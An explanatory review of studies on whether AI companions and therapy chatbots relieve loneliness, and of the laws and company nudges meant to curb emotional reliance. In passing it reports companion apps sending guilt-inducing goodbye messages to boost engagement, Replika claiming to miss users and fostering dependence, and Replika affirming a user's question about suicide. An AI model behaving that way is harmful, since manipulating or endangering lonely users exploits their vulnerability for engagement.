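# Research on whether AI companions and therapy chatbots relieve loneliness and improve mental health

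## Why does evidence of benefit matter to the dispute over break reminders and reliance warnings?

Many people now talk to chatbots for comfort, company or help with their feelings (emotional use). Some report feeling less lonely or less depressed afterwards, and researchers have begun to study whether the relief is real and how long it lasts. Other users have developed emotional dependence, meaning that they need a chatbot in a way that they find hard to control or that harms the rest of their lives. Lawmakers and AI companies have responded with reliance nudges, which are messages or design features meant to reduce emotional reliance, such as a prompt to take a break.

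A nudge sent to every user also reaches the people the chatbot is helping. A reminder to stop would only briefly irritate users if emotional use helped nobody, but if it helps some people a lot, the reminder may deprive them of some of that benefit. Critics of nudges therefore rely on evidence of benefit, especially three pieces of research: a survey of Replika users by Maples and colleagues (2024), the loneliness experiments of De Freitas and colleagues (published in 2026), and Dartmouth's trial of the Therabot chatbot (2025).

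### Three kinds of chatbot

These studies cover three kinds of product. Replika is an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Therabot is a therapy chatbot, designed to relieve mental health symptoms with methods from psychotherapy. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that some people also talk to about their troubles.

A result for one kind of chatbot may not hold for another. People who enrol in a trial of a therapy chatbot want treatment and hope eventually not to need it, whereas people who sign up for Replika want company, which has no natural end. The commercial incentives can differ too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps, five of which answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, that increased engagement. ChatGPT's users are so varied that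 an average across all of them reveals little about those who confide in it.

### Nudges in law and in company policy

The main reliance nudges work in different ways, so evidence that one fails or harms users does not automatically count against the others. A break reminder interrupts a long session and suggests stopping. A "not human" notice tells users they are talking to software. A chatbot's own replies can also point users towards friends, family or a professional.

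The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The rule covers adults and children, whether or not they show signs of dependence. The definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, effective since November 5, 2025, limits the rule to systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition exempts products whose primary purpose is efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the rule may well not cover general-purpose assistants.

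California requires less for adults. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, an operator must tell adults that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

The state has already voted to replace those rules for minors. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported the bill. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires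 usage reminders and periodic notices that the child is dealing with AI. By default it limits a child to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change the limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support".

The children's protections may also affect adults, because an operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply them to everyone. The law also defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, regardless of how it is marketed, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants, according to the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*.

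New York's newest law regulates the chatbot's conduct instead of adding reminders. For users under 18, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) bans chatbot messages that imply a personal relationship with the user or encourage the user to self-isolate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The three-hour notice stays in place.

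OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how ChatGPT shows gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions and how the company trains its models to encourage connection with other people. In one sample conversation, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model welcomes the compliment, adds that the user deserves connection with others too, and continues the conversation by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. This reply differs greatly from a fixed notice on a timer, although both are reliance nudges.

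### The case for nudges

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of AI risks, discusses emotional dependence and cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment in a given week. OpenAI tries to distinguish these users from people with healthy engagement by looking for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships or obligations. The newsletter Platformer put the number at 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

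The estimate is rough because, as OpenAI warns, these conversations are hard to detect, its numbers may change significantly, and catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. The percentage also covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet, so it doesn't show whether dependence is rare among the people the dispute is about, those who use it for comfort. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of weekly users talked to ChatGPT for comfort and that all the attached users were among them. Then the attached users, 0.15% of all users, would be 5% of those who talked to it for comfort.

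Users report both relief and dependence. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one respondent says chatbots ease their loneliness and make it easier to get through each day. Another says they have become so dependent on chatbots for support that it hinders them from seeking help from friends, family or professionals. A reply that points towards other people seems sensible for the second respondent.

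Research on heavy use lends support to break reminders. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. This correlation may exist because long sessions made people feel worse, or because people who already felt worse stayed longer. A break reminder would help much more in the first case.

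The argument for the "not human" notice is psychological. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) quotes the New York lawmaker Alex Bores, who accepted that users know they are talking to an AI. He argued that over time they start to treat it as a human anyway, and that an interruption disrupts the attachment as it forms.

People can support safeguards without denying that chatbots help. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a follow-up bill, accepts that chatbots at their best can ease loneliness or improve social skills. It still supports safeguards, on the ground that overuse could disrupt people's personal and professional lives.

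### The critics' argument

The critics object to blanket discouragement, which means applying reliance nudges to all emotional use, whoever the user is and whatever the use. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Emotional use helps some people.
2. A blanket nudge reaches those people too.
3. The nudge may reduce the help they get, or add distress of its own.
4. So operators should nudge selectively.

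Studies of benefit bear on step 1. Step 2 is true almost by definition. Step 3 is about what nudges do, so a study in which nobody received a nudge cannot establish it, however large the benefit it finds. Step 4 follows from the earlier steps only if nudges harm the people the chatbot helps more than they protect the people it harms, and if operators have some way to tell the two groups apart. The false alarms in OpenAI's detection suggest that operators would do this imperfectly.

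Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argue in detail for step 3 in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. They first observe that people who bond with chatbots already know what they are talking to. Their earlier study found Replika users in long-term friendships and romances who fully understood that they were talking to a chatbot, Laestadius told Kokal (2026) in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also describes people who bond with chatbots while knowing what they are.

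Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that a reminder could backfire. People confide in a chatbot partly because it is not human and will not judge or tease them. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder that the chatbot is not human might strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. It might also hurt people who already feel isolated to hear again that their one source of support is not a person. At worst, they fear, a vulnerable user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. They point to a final message in which a young person who died by suicide expressed that wish.

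No trial has tested this argument, and part of its evidence is indirect. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. But a companion suddenly acting out of character is much harsher than a line of text every three hours. The observation that users already know the truth also doesn't quite answer Bores, who said the same. The disagreement is over the effect of reminding them. Bores expects their attachment to weaken, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think it may grow or become painful.

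The wording of a notice could matter a good deal. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo said New York's notice includes the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". A bill before the New York State Senate contained that statement, but the enacted section does not, so the notice New Yorkers receive can be blander than the one Campos-Castillo described.

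The paper also concerns only "not human" reminders, so it gives no direct reason to drop break reminders or replies that point users to other people. Even for "not human" reminders, its authors want better timing and wording, and they expect those reminders to do less harm in conversations of low emotional intensity. Laestadius told Kokal that chatbots should never lie to users about their status.

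A direct test would show the nudge to a random half of a chatbot's users and compare the two groups' loneliness and dependence some weeks later. A limited search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Laestadius told Kokal that such work is difficult because the users who matter most are in emotional crisis, ethical approval is hard to get, and the chatbot companies hold the data. OpenAI's published results do not show whether such nudges help users. The company estimates that an update cut the ChatGPT replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%, but that figure does not measure how the replies affected users.

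### How to read the studies of benefit

Surveys can show that some users believe a chatbot helped them, and which kinds of people say so, but not how those users would have felt without it. A survey that recruits only current users also misses everyone who stopped using the chatbot because it disappointed them.

A randomised trial deals with the first problem by letting chance decide who gets the chatbot. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is probably an effect of the assignment. The meaning of that difference depends on what the other group did. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for instance, some participants chatted with Replika while others played word games, so both groups had a daily activity on a screen.

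Many treatment trials use a waitlist control, a comparison group that gets no treatment during the trial and is offered it afterwards. People tend to join trials when they feel especially bad, and some would recover without treatment, so the waitlist group shows how much of the improvement would have come with time. This comparison does not separate the effects of a chatbot's therapeutic methods from the effects of attention or of expecting to get better.

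The timing of the measurement matters as much. Momentary loneliness is how lonely someone feels right now, rather than over weeks or months. A person might rate their loneliness at 60 out of 100 before a conversation with a chatbot, 50 after it, and 60 again the next morning. Repeated short-term relief is consistent with two rival hypotheses about the longer run. The displacement hypothesis is that chatbot use replaces contact with people, so the person feels better each evening while their friendships weaken. The stimulation hypothesis is that chatbot use encourages contact with people, perhaps by giving a shy person practice. Researchers can't distinguish between the two with a measurement taken ten minutes after the conversation.

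Researchers often report the size of a benefit as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, if after a month a chatbot group averages 45 on a 100-point loneliness scale and a waitlist group averages 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in each, d is 5 divided by 20, or 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of the chatbot group are less lonely than the average person on the waitlist; 50% would mean no effect. If the chatbot group averaged 40 instead, d would be 0.5 and the share about 69%. The same chatbot would probably have a smaller d when compared with word games than with a waitlist, so a larger d in one trial doesn't necessarily mean a better chatbot.

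## What do surveys of companion users show about loneliness and suicide?

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. All were adults who had used the app for more than a month, and about three quarters lived in the United States. The Stanford researchers emailed randomly chosen people on a list of the app's users and offered a $20 gift card for completing a 40-to-60-minute questionnaire. They collected the answers in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release.

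At the time, Replika used both a language model, which composed new replies, and scripted dialogues, some of them written by clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley. Users who asked for help could have a conversation in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, but therapy was not the app's main purpose. If a user typed certain words about depression, suicide or abuse, the app immediately referred them to human help, such as a crisis line.

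On a standard loneliness questionnaire, 90% of the students using Replika counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely. On another questionnaire, 90% reported medium to high social support. Nobody had measured these students before they started using Replika, so the scores can't show whether it provided that support or whether it made them more or less lonely. Maples and colleagues say it is unclear whether loneliness drew the students to Replika.

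The evidence of benefit comes from students' answers to open questions, which the researchers sorted into types of outcome. By their count, 63.3% of students reported at least one benefit. About 18% described something like therapy, and 24% described changes in their lives, such as coping better with stress in a relationship. The most common outcome, in 501 cases, was having Replika as a friend or companion. Many of these students said they felt less anxious or more supported, but the category partly describes how they used the app. It was the only benefit for 272 students, so if it isn't counted as a benefit, the share who benefited falls to about 36%.

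Complaints were rare. One student felt dependent on Replika, two disliked its sexual conversations and five objected to paid upgrades.

Excluding the thirty students who credited Replika with preventing suicide, 23% said it stimulated their human relationships, 8% said it displaced them, and 69% reported neither. If a quarter of those who reported neither had in fact drifted away from other people, and the rest had noticed no change, displacement would have been slightly more common than stimulation. Students may also have missed displacement in themselves, since people don't always notice that they have stopped accepting invitations.

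### Thirty reports about suicide

Thirty students wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said it had at least once been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life". These students were no lonelier than the rest, but 23% of them mentioned feeling depressed, compared with 6% of the others.

Thirty out of 1,006 is 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 4.2%. That interval accounts for chance variation between random samples of users, but not for the ways this group differed from Replika's users in general. People who like an app are more likely to spend most of an hour answering questions about it. The survey also excluded students who quit within a month, did not seek out those who quit later, and could not include anyone who had died.

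The 3% is also a share of all participants, not of those who had been suicidal. Because the reports were unprompted, there is no count of participants who had been suicidal or of those who felt worse after talking to Replika. The thirty could be most of the suicidal students or a small minority.

The paper is inconsistent about what the thirty reported. According to the abstract, they said that Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", but according to the results section, they said it stopped them from attempting suicide. The second claim is much stronger, because many people who think about suicide never attempt it. Students can report from experience that a conversation ended their suicidal thoughts, but they have to guess whether they would have attempted suicide without it, and these students were looking back on past crises. The study had no comparison group of suicidal students without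 Replika to show how many get through such crises without attempting suicide.

The reports are still good evidence that some people in a suicidal crisis turn to an AI companion and afterwards believe that it saved them. The students gave these reports without being asked a leading question, and others with the same experience may not have mentioned it, so the true number may be higher. This is a reason to be careful about interrupting such conversations.

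The students' reports are a poor argument against pointing users towards human help. The version of Replika they used already referred people to crisis lines when they typed certain words, and some of the benefit may have come from those referrals. Critics of blanket discouragement could also accept referrals made only when a user shows signs of crisis.

Maples and colleagues cautioned that, because of selection bias and possible evidence to the contrary, their positive findings needed further study before anyone drew conclusions about efficacy. Others were less careful in publicizing the study. Euronews (2024) reported that researchers had found chatbots to "help struggling students avoid suicide". 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* describes how Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cited the suicide finding on podcasts to promote the app. Someone who appeared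 to represent the company announced on Reddit that the study showed how Replika "can help people feel better and live happier lives". One user replied that this might have been true in 2021, but that later changes had made the app emotionally abusive.

404 Media also found a Reddit post by a user who had received the invitation to the study from Replika. This makes it more likely that people on good terms with the app took part, but it doesn't mean that the company influenced the results. Maples and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2024) names a Stanford institute as the funder. In January 2025, three advocacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Replika's advertisements misrepresented studies of its efficacy (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

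### Evidence of harm from the same app

In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) documented harms among Replika users. They searched the app's Reddit community for words related to mental health and analysed 582 relevant posts from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 218 described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones, with some describing both.

Much of the harm came from emotional dependence. Replika told users that it missed them and felt lonely, and some came to feel responsible for it. One user felt guilty about neglecting their Replika and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Others were distraught when a software update changed their companion's character. When one user asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, Replika answered "it would, yes". Yet several suicidal users in the same community said that talking to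 Replika had helped them significantly, and one described it as a lifeline.

The 218 negative posts and the 63.3% of students who reported a benefit can both be accurate, because the two groups were selected differently. People often post on a forum because something has gone wrong, while the students had accepted an invitation to a paid survey. The posts end only months before the survey began, so changes to the app probably explain less of the contrast than the difference in who took part. Neither source shows how common help or harm is among all users.

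In the posts, lonely users mostly said they had sought out Replika because they were already lonely. The high rate of loneliness among companion users is therefore weak evidence that companions cause it.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to address this problem by adding comparison groups. They matched 1,984 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" with people whose earlier posts were similar but who discussed ChatGPT and its rivals, voice assistants, or no AI. They compared each person's posts in the year before their first post in a Replika community with those in the year after. Lonely and suicidal language, as identified by software, increased more among the Replika users than in any comparison group. The estimated difference for suicidal language was 28% to 52%, depending on the group.

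This is more worrying than a count of complaints, but Yuan and colleagues accept that their study cannot establish causation. A bereavement or breakup could lead someone both to join a Replika community and to write about despair. The researchers also collected each person's whole Reddit history, including the Replika posts, so part of the increase may come from those posts themselves. Loneliness is a natural subject in Replika communities, and nobody in the group had posted there before.

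Interviews with 18 companion users fit both displacement, in which a chatbot replaces human contact, and stimulation, in which it encourages human contact. One user no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. Another used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend after they had run out of things to say to each other.

### Studies that followed people over time

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. The study was not limited to users of one app. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that between 26% and 30% of participants used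 chatbots socially at any given time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so the results cover more than AI companions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk and Dunn found this two-way pattern when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

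Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* by saying that a person's general sense of connection changes slowly, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but the isolation result could also be a fluke of one survey question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Dunn adds that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who made up more than two fifths of the students in the Replika survey.

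Other surveys have found mixed results for users of this kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. The two results may be compatible, since the number of friends a person has doesn't determine whether they feel lonely.

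Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, romantic partners and other personas. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of these users again. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, and how much they used them for companionship and confided in them.

On all three measures, heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users a year later, and heavier use at that point went with lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The links behind the paper's subtitle, which states that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being through lower human interaction, are very weak. Initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being, and its indirect effects, through continued use or in-person contact, were about −0.02 to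 −0.03. An effect of −0.03 means someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would have later well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower by that route, a difference too small for any one person to notice.

Dropout makes such small effects harder to trust. Almost 63% of the participants did not return, many because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Participants who had used the chatbots most intensively or had higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from causes they did not observe.

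Even if no one had dropped out, the study would not have shown that chatbots displace in-person contact, because the researchers measured that contact only in the second survey, alongside later chatbot use and well-being. The results would look the same whether people lost touch with friends and then used Character.AI more, or neglected their friends for the chatbot.

Folk and Dunn's repeated measurements show the order of events more clearly, but order alone does not establish cause. A person who is slowly becoming depressed might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel cut off from other people by July, with the depression causing both. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as breakups and moves, but a gradual decline in mood is not such an event. A randomised trial would deal with this problem.

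## Do experiments show that AI companions reduce loneliness, and for how long?

Experiments give good evidence that a friendly chatbot can make people feel somewhat less lonely for a short time. The evidence that it makes them less lonely over weeks or months is weaker and more mixed.

The best-known experiments are in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and three co-authors built an AI companion called Jessie on OpenAI's language models and paid people they recruited online to talk to it. They measured momentary loneliness on a 100-point scale by asking participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel left out".

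### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023 the researchers assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. Another group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person.

Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who knowingly talked to the chatbot (d = 0.25), and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another participant (d = 0.24). It did not change significantly among the YouTube viewers, and it rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing. People who talked to the chatbot also felt less lonely and more connected afterwards than they had predicted, so they were probably not just reporting the relief they expected.

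The researchers described the chatbot as "on par" with another person, but with only 54 people in the chatbot group and 46 in the human group, finding no difference is weak evidence that there is none. By a rough calculation from the working paper's statistics, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two drops in loneliness runs from about 7 points in favour of the human to about 6 points in favour of the chatbot. Both drops were only about 7 points, so the human conversation could have been much more effective than the chatbot, or much less.

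The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid task, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend. Assignment to a human partner was not fully random, because anyone who waited a minute without finding a partner talked to the chatbot posing as a person instead.

The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is uncertain too. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points among people who watched YouTube, just short of statistical significance, and by 6.8 points among those who used the chatbot. The same rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the difference. The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, although part of it arose because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier.

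The researchers excluded just over half of the people they had recruited (305 of 601) for failing a comprehension check. About three quarters of those excluded had wrongly answered one confusing question about what the survey had asked them. The results held when the researchers ignored that question and included the people who had failed it.

Asking people about loneliness before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement after it, so in a later experiment the researchers asked 713 people only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to Jessie and 36.9 among those who had talked to a chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion (d = 0.40).

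### A week of daily chats

In April 2024 the researchers tested whether the chatbot would still relieve loneliness when people used it repeatedly. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a more advanced version of Jessie that could remember earlier conversations. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day. The main analysis covered the 314 people in the chatbot group and the 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

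Loneliness fell after the chat on every day of the week, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and then stayed fairly steady. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included those who had left.

Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 in the control group. If relief had built up from one chat to the next, the chatbot group should have improved faster than the control group, which only answered questions. The decline may have had causes other than the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins caring. Participants may also have answered the same questions more casually each time.

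The experiment shows repeated momentary relief, which has some value for a person who feels lonely every evening, but it does not show that the person becomes less lonely in general. The working paper's abstract said that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", while the abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers more narrowly to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas writes that the benefits do not accumulate across sessions.

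*Can AI make us less lonely?*, a newspaper article by De Freitas in To Vima, makes the effects sound larger than they were. It reports drops of 20 "percentage points" after a single chat and 16 over the week, but these are percentages of the starting scores. On the 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 and 6 points.

### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues proposed that talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely because they feel heard, meaning that they feel the chatbot has understood them and responded with attention and respect. To test this, they randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk to Jessie, to an assistant that gave formal answers without emotional responses, or to the chatbot that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

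Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the unemotional assistant, and did not change significantly with the restricted chatbot. Participants also rated how heard they felt on a 100-point scale, averaging 70.6 with Jessie and 24.9 with the assistant. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about 6.1 points of the 6.6-point difference in loneliness reduction to feeling heard, and less to how competent the chatbot seemed.

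The experiment shows that the way a chatbot talks affects how lonely people feel after the chat. It gives weaker evidence that feeling heard is the cause, because participants rated how heard they felt and how lonely they were in the same sitting. Someone in a good mood after the chat might have answered both sets of questions more favorably. The journal version also finds that neither distraction nor disclosing something personal is enough to explain the relief.

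Besides making the assistant less warm, the researchers called it "AI assistant" instead of Jessie and, while it composed a reply, showed users a notice that it was processing their request. Its messages also appear to have carried the label "Message generated by AI system". The experiment can't separate the label's effect from that of the colder replies, so it doesn't establish whether the label itself made people feel less heard, which would matter to the dispute over "not human" notices. In the 15-minute experiment, at least, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot they knew was an AI.

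### Trials lasting weeks or months

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment that Ruo-Ning Li led at the university. The experiment's senior author, psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, also co-wrote the year-long survey of chatbot use and loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities: texting a first-year student they did not know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

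Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, but chatting with Sam briefly left students in a less negative mood than journaling did.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which counts against the idea that feeling heard is enough. Li's explanation is that students could receive support from Sam but could not give any back, and that people need to feel they matter to someone. Students were indeed more likely to reciprocate when their partner was a person. A simpler explanation is that students may have made friends with the classmates they texted for two weeks, which should affect their answers to questions about lacking companionship.

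De Freitas objects to the comparison because the students in the human group had briefly met their partners in person beforehand, and because it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Both could have favoured the human partners. Neither explains why Sam did no better than a one-sentence journal entry, although students might have found a chatbot with a poor memory unusually disappointing by the second week.

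The trial that compared Replika with word games also found no overall benefit. According to De Freitas's summary, 183 people did one or the other for 21 days, and the Replika users ended up no less lonely than the word-game players. Their relationships with other people did not get better or worse overall. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, which is some evidence against the idea that everyone who tries a companion gets hooked.

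Other trials have had more encouraging results. In a six-week study that De Freitas co-wrote, a wellness-oriented companion reduced loneliness among college students compared with no intervention, and the students also felt more connected to their university. This is evidence that the benefit can last beyond the minutes after a chat, and it fits the stimulation hypothesis better than the displacement hypothesis. But the comparison group received nothing, so any pleasant daily programme might have worked as well.

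The longest trial took place in China. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika that included sharing their emotions, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. The other had access to counselling and attended mental health events, and teachers were encouraged to pay attention to their needs. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months, and also less socially anxious.

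If the result is sound, it is the best evidence that a companion can durably reduce loneliness in people who badly need it, but it needs replication. Hedrih points out that the students probably knew which group was supposed to improve, which could have influenced their answers. The trial is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the students followed a detailed plan that had them regularly reflect on their feelings, while an ordinary user might just open an app when nobody else is awake.

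### Randomised results about ChatGPT

The month-long OpenAI and MIT study is easy to misread because it was a randomised trial, but its most quoted finding did not come from the random assignment. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice styles, and about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but they also tended to be less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT.

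Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT beyond a short daily minimum, so the finding that the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less is only a correlation. The trial also had no comparison group without AI, as De Freitas notes, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made its users more or less lonely than they would have been without it.

A more recent experiment addressed that question by taking AI away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and enforced the break with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. They included the one-day group partly so that all participants would experience giving something up.

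Loneliness fell slightly more in the 14-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation (β = −0.10), half the conventional threshold for a small effect. That group also reported more frequent in-person contact and more social support. Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.16), although only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

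Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. In about 42% of the written comments, participants reported little or no change in their social lives. Participants knew they had given up AI, so some of the small effect could have come from expecting a break to help.

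This is experimental evidence of displacement, but the chatbot may have displaced mostly the small exchanges that come with asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who use a chatbot for comfort. Two weeks without it could have a quite different effect on someone who has nobody to ask.

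### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured it right after a conversation, while Li and colleagues compared the start and end of a two-week period. A chatbot could lift someone's mood every evening and still leave their loneliness unchanged after two weeks. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes almost this pattern among Li's students, whose negative moods eased right after they texted the chatbot.

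Time scale can't explain all of the difference in results, because the six-week trial and the Chinese trial found benefits that lasted longer. The comparison groups may explain some of it. Researchers compared the wellness companion with no intervention, and Replika with campus support that students may or may not have used much. In the two longer trials that found no benefit, the comparison group also had a small daily task, a journal entry or a word game. Perhaps some of the benefit comes from having a daily routine that a researcher takes an interest in.

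The participants differed too. De Freitas's were ordinary adults recruited online, with average loneliness scores mostly in the thirties out of 100. When the researchers asked a separate group of 42 people how they used technology to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned an AI companion. Li's students had just arrived at a university, where they had many chances to make friends instead of talking to a chatbot. Dunn accepts that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The Chinese result suggests that severe loneliness might matter, but one trial can't establish whether the result was due to the severity of the students' loneliness, the structured plan or their expectations.

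There is too little evidence to tell whether AI companions reduce loneliness in older people. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials of chatbots and assistive robots, with 190 participants in total. The average effect favoured the technology but was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ranged from a very large benefit to a large harm.

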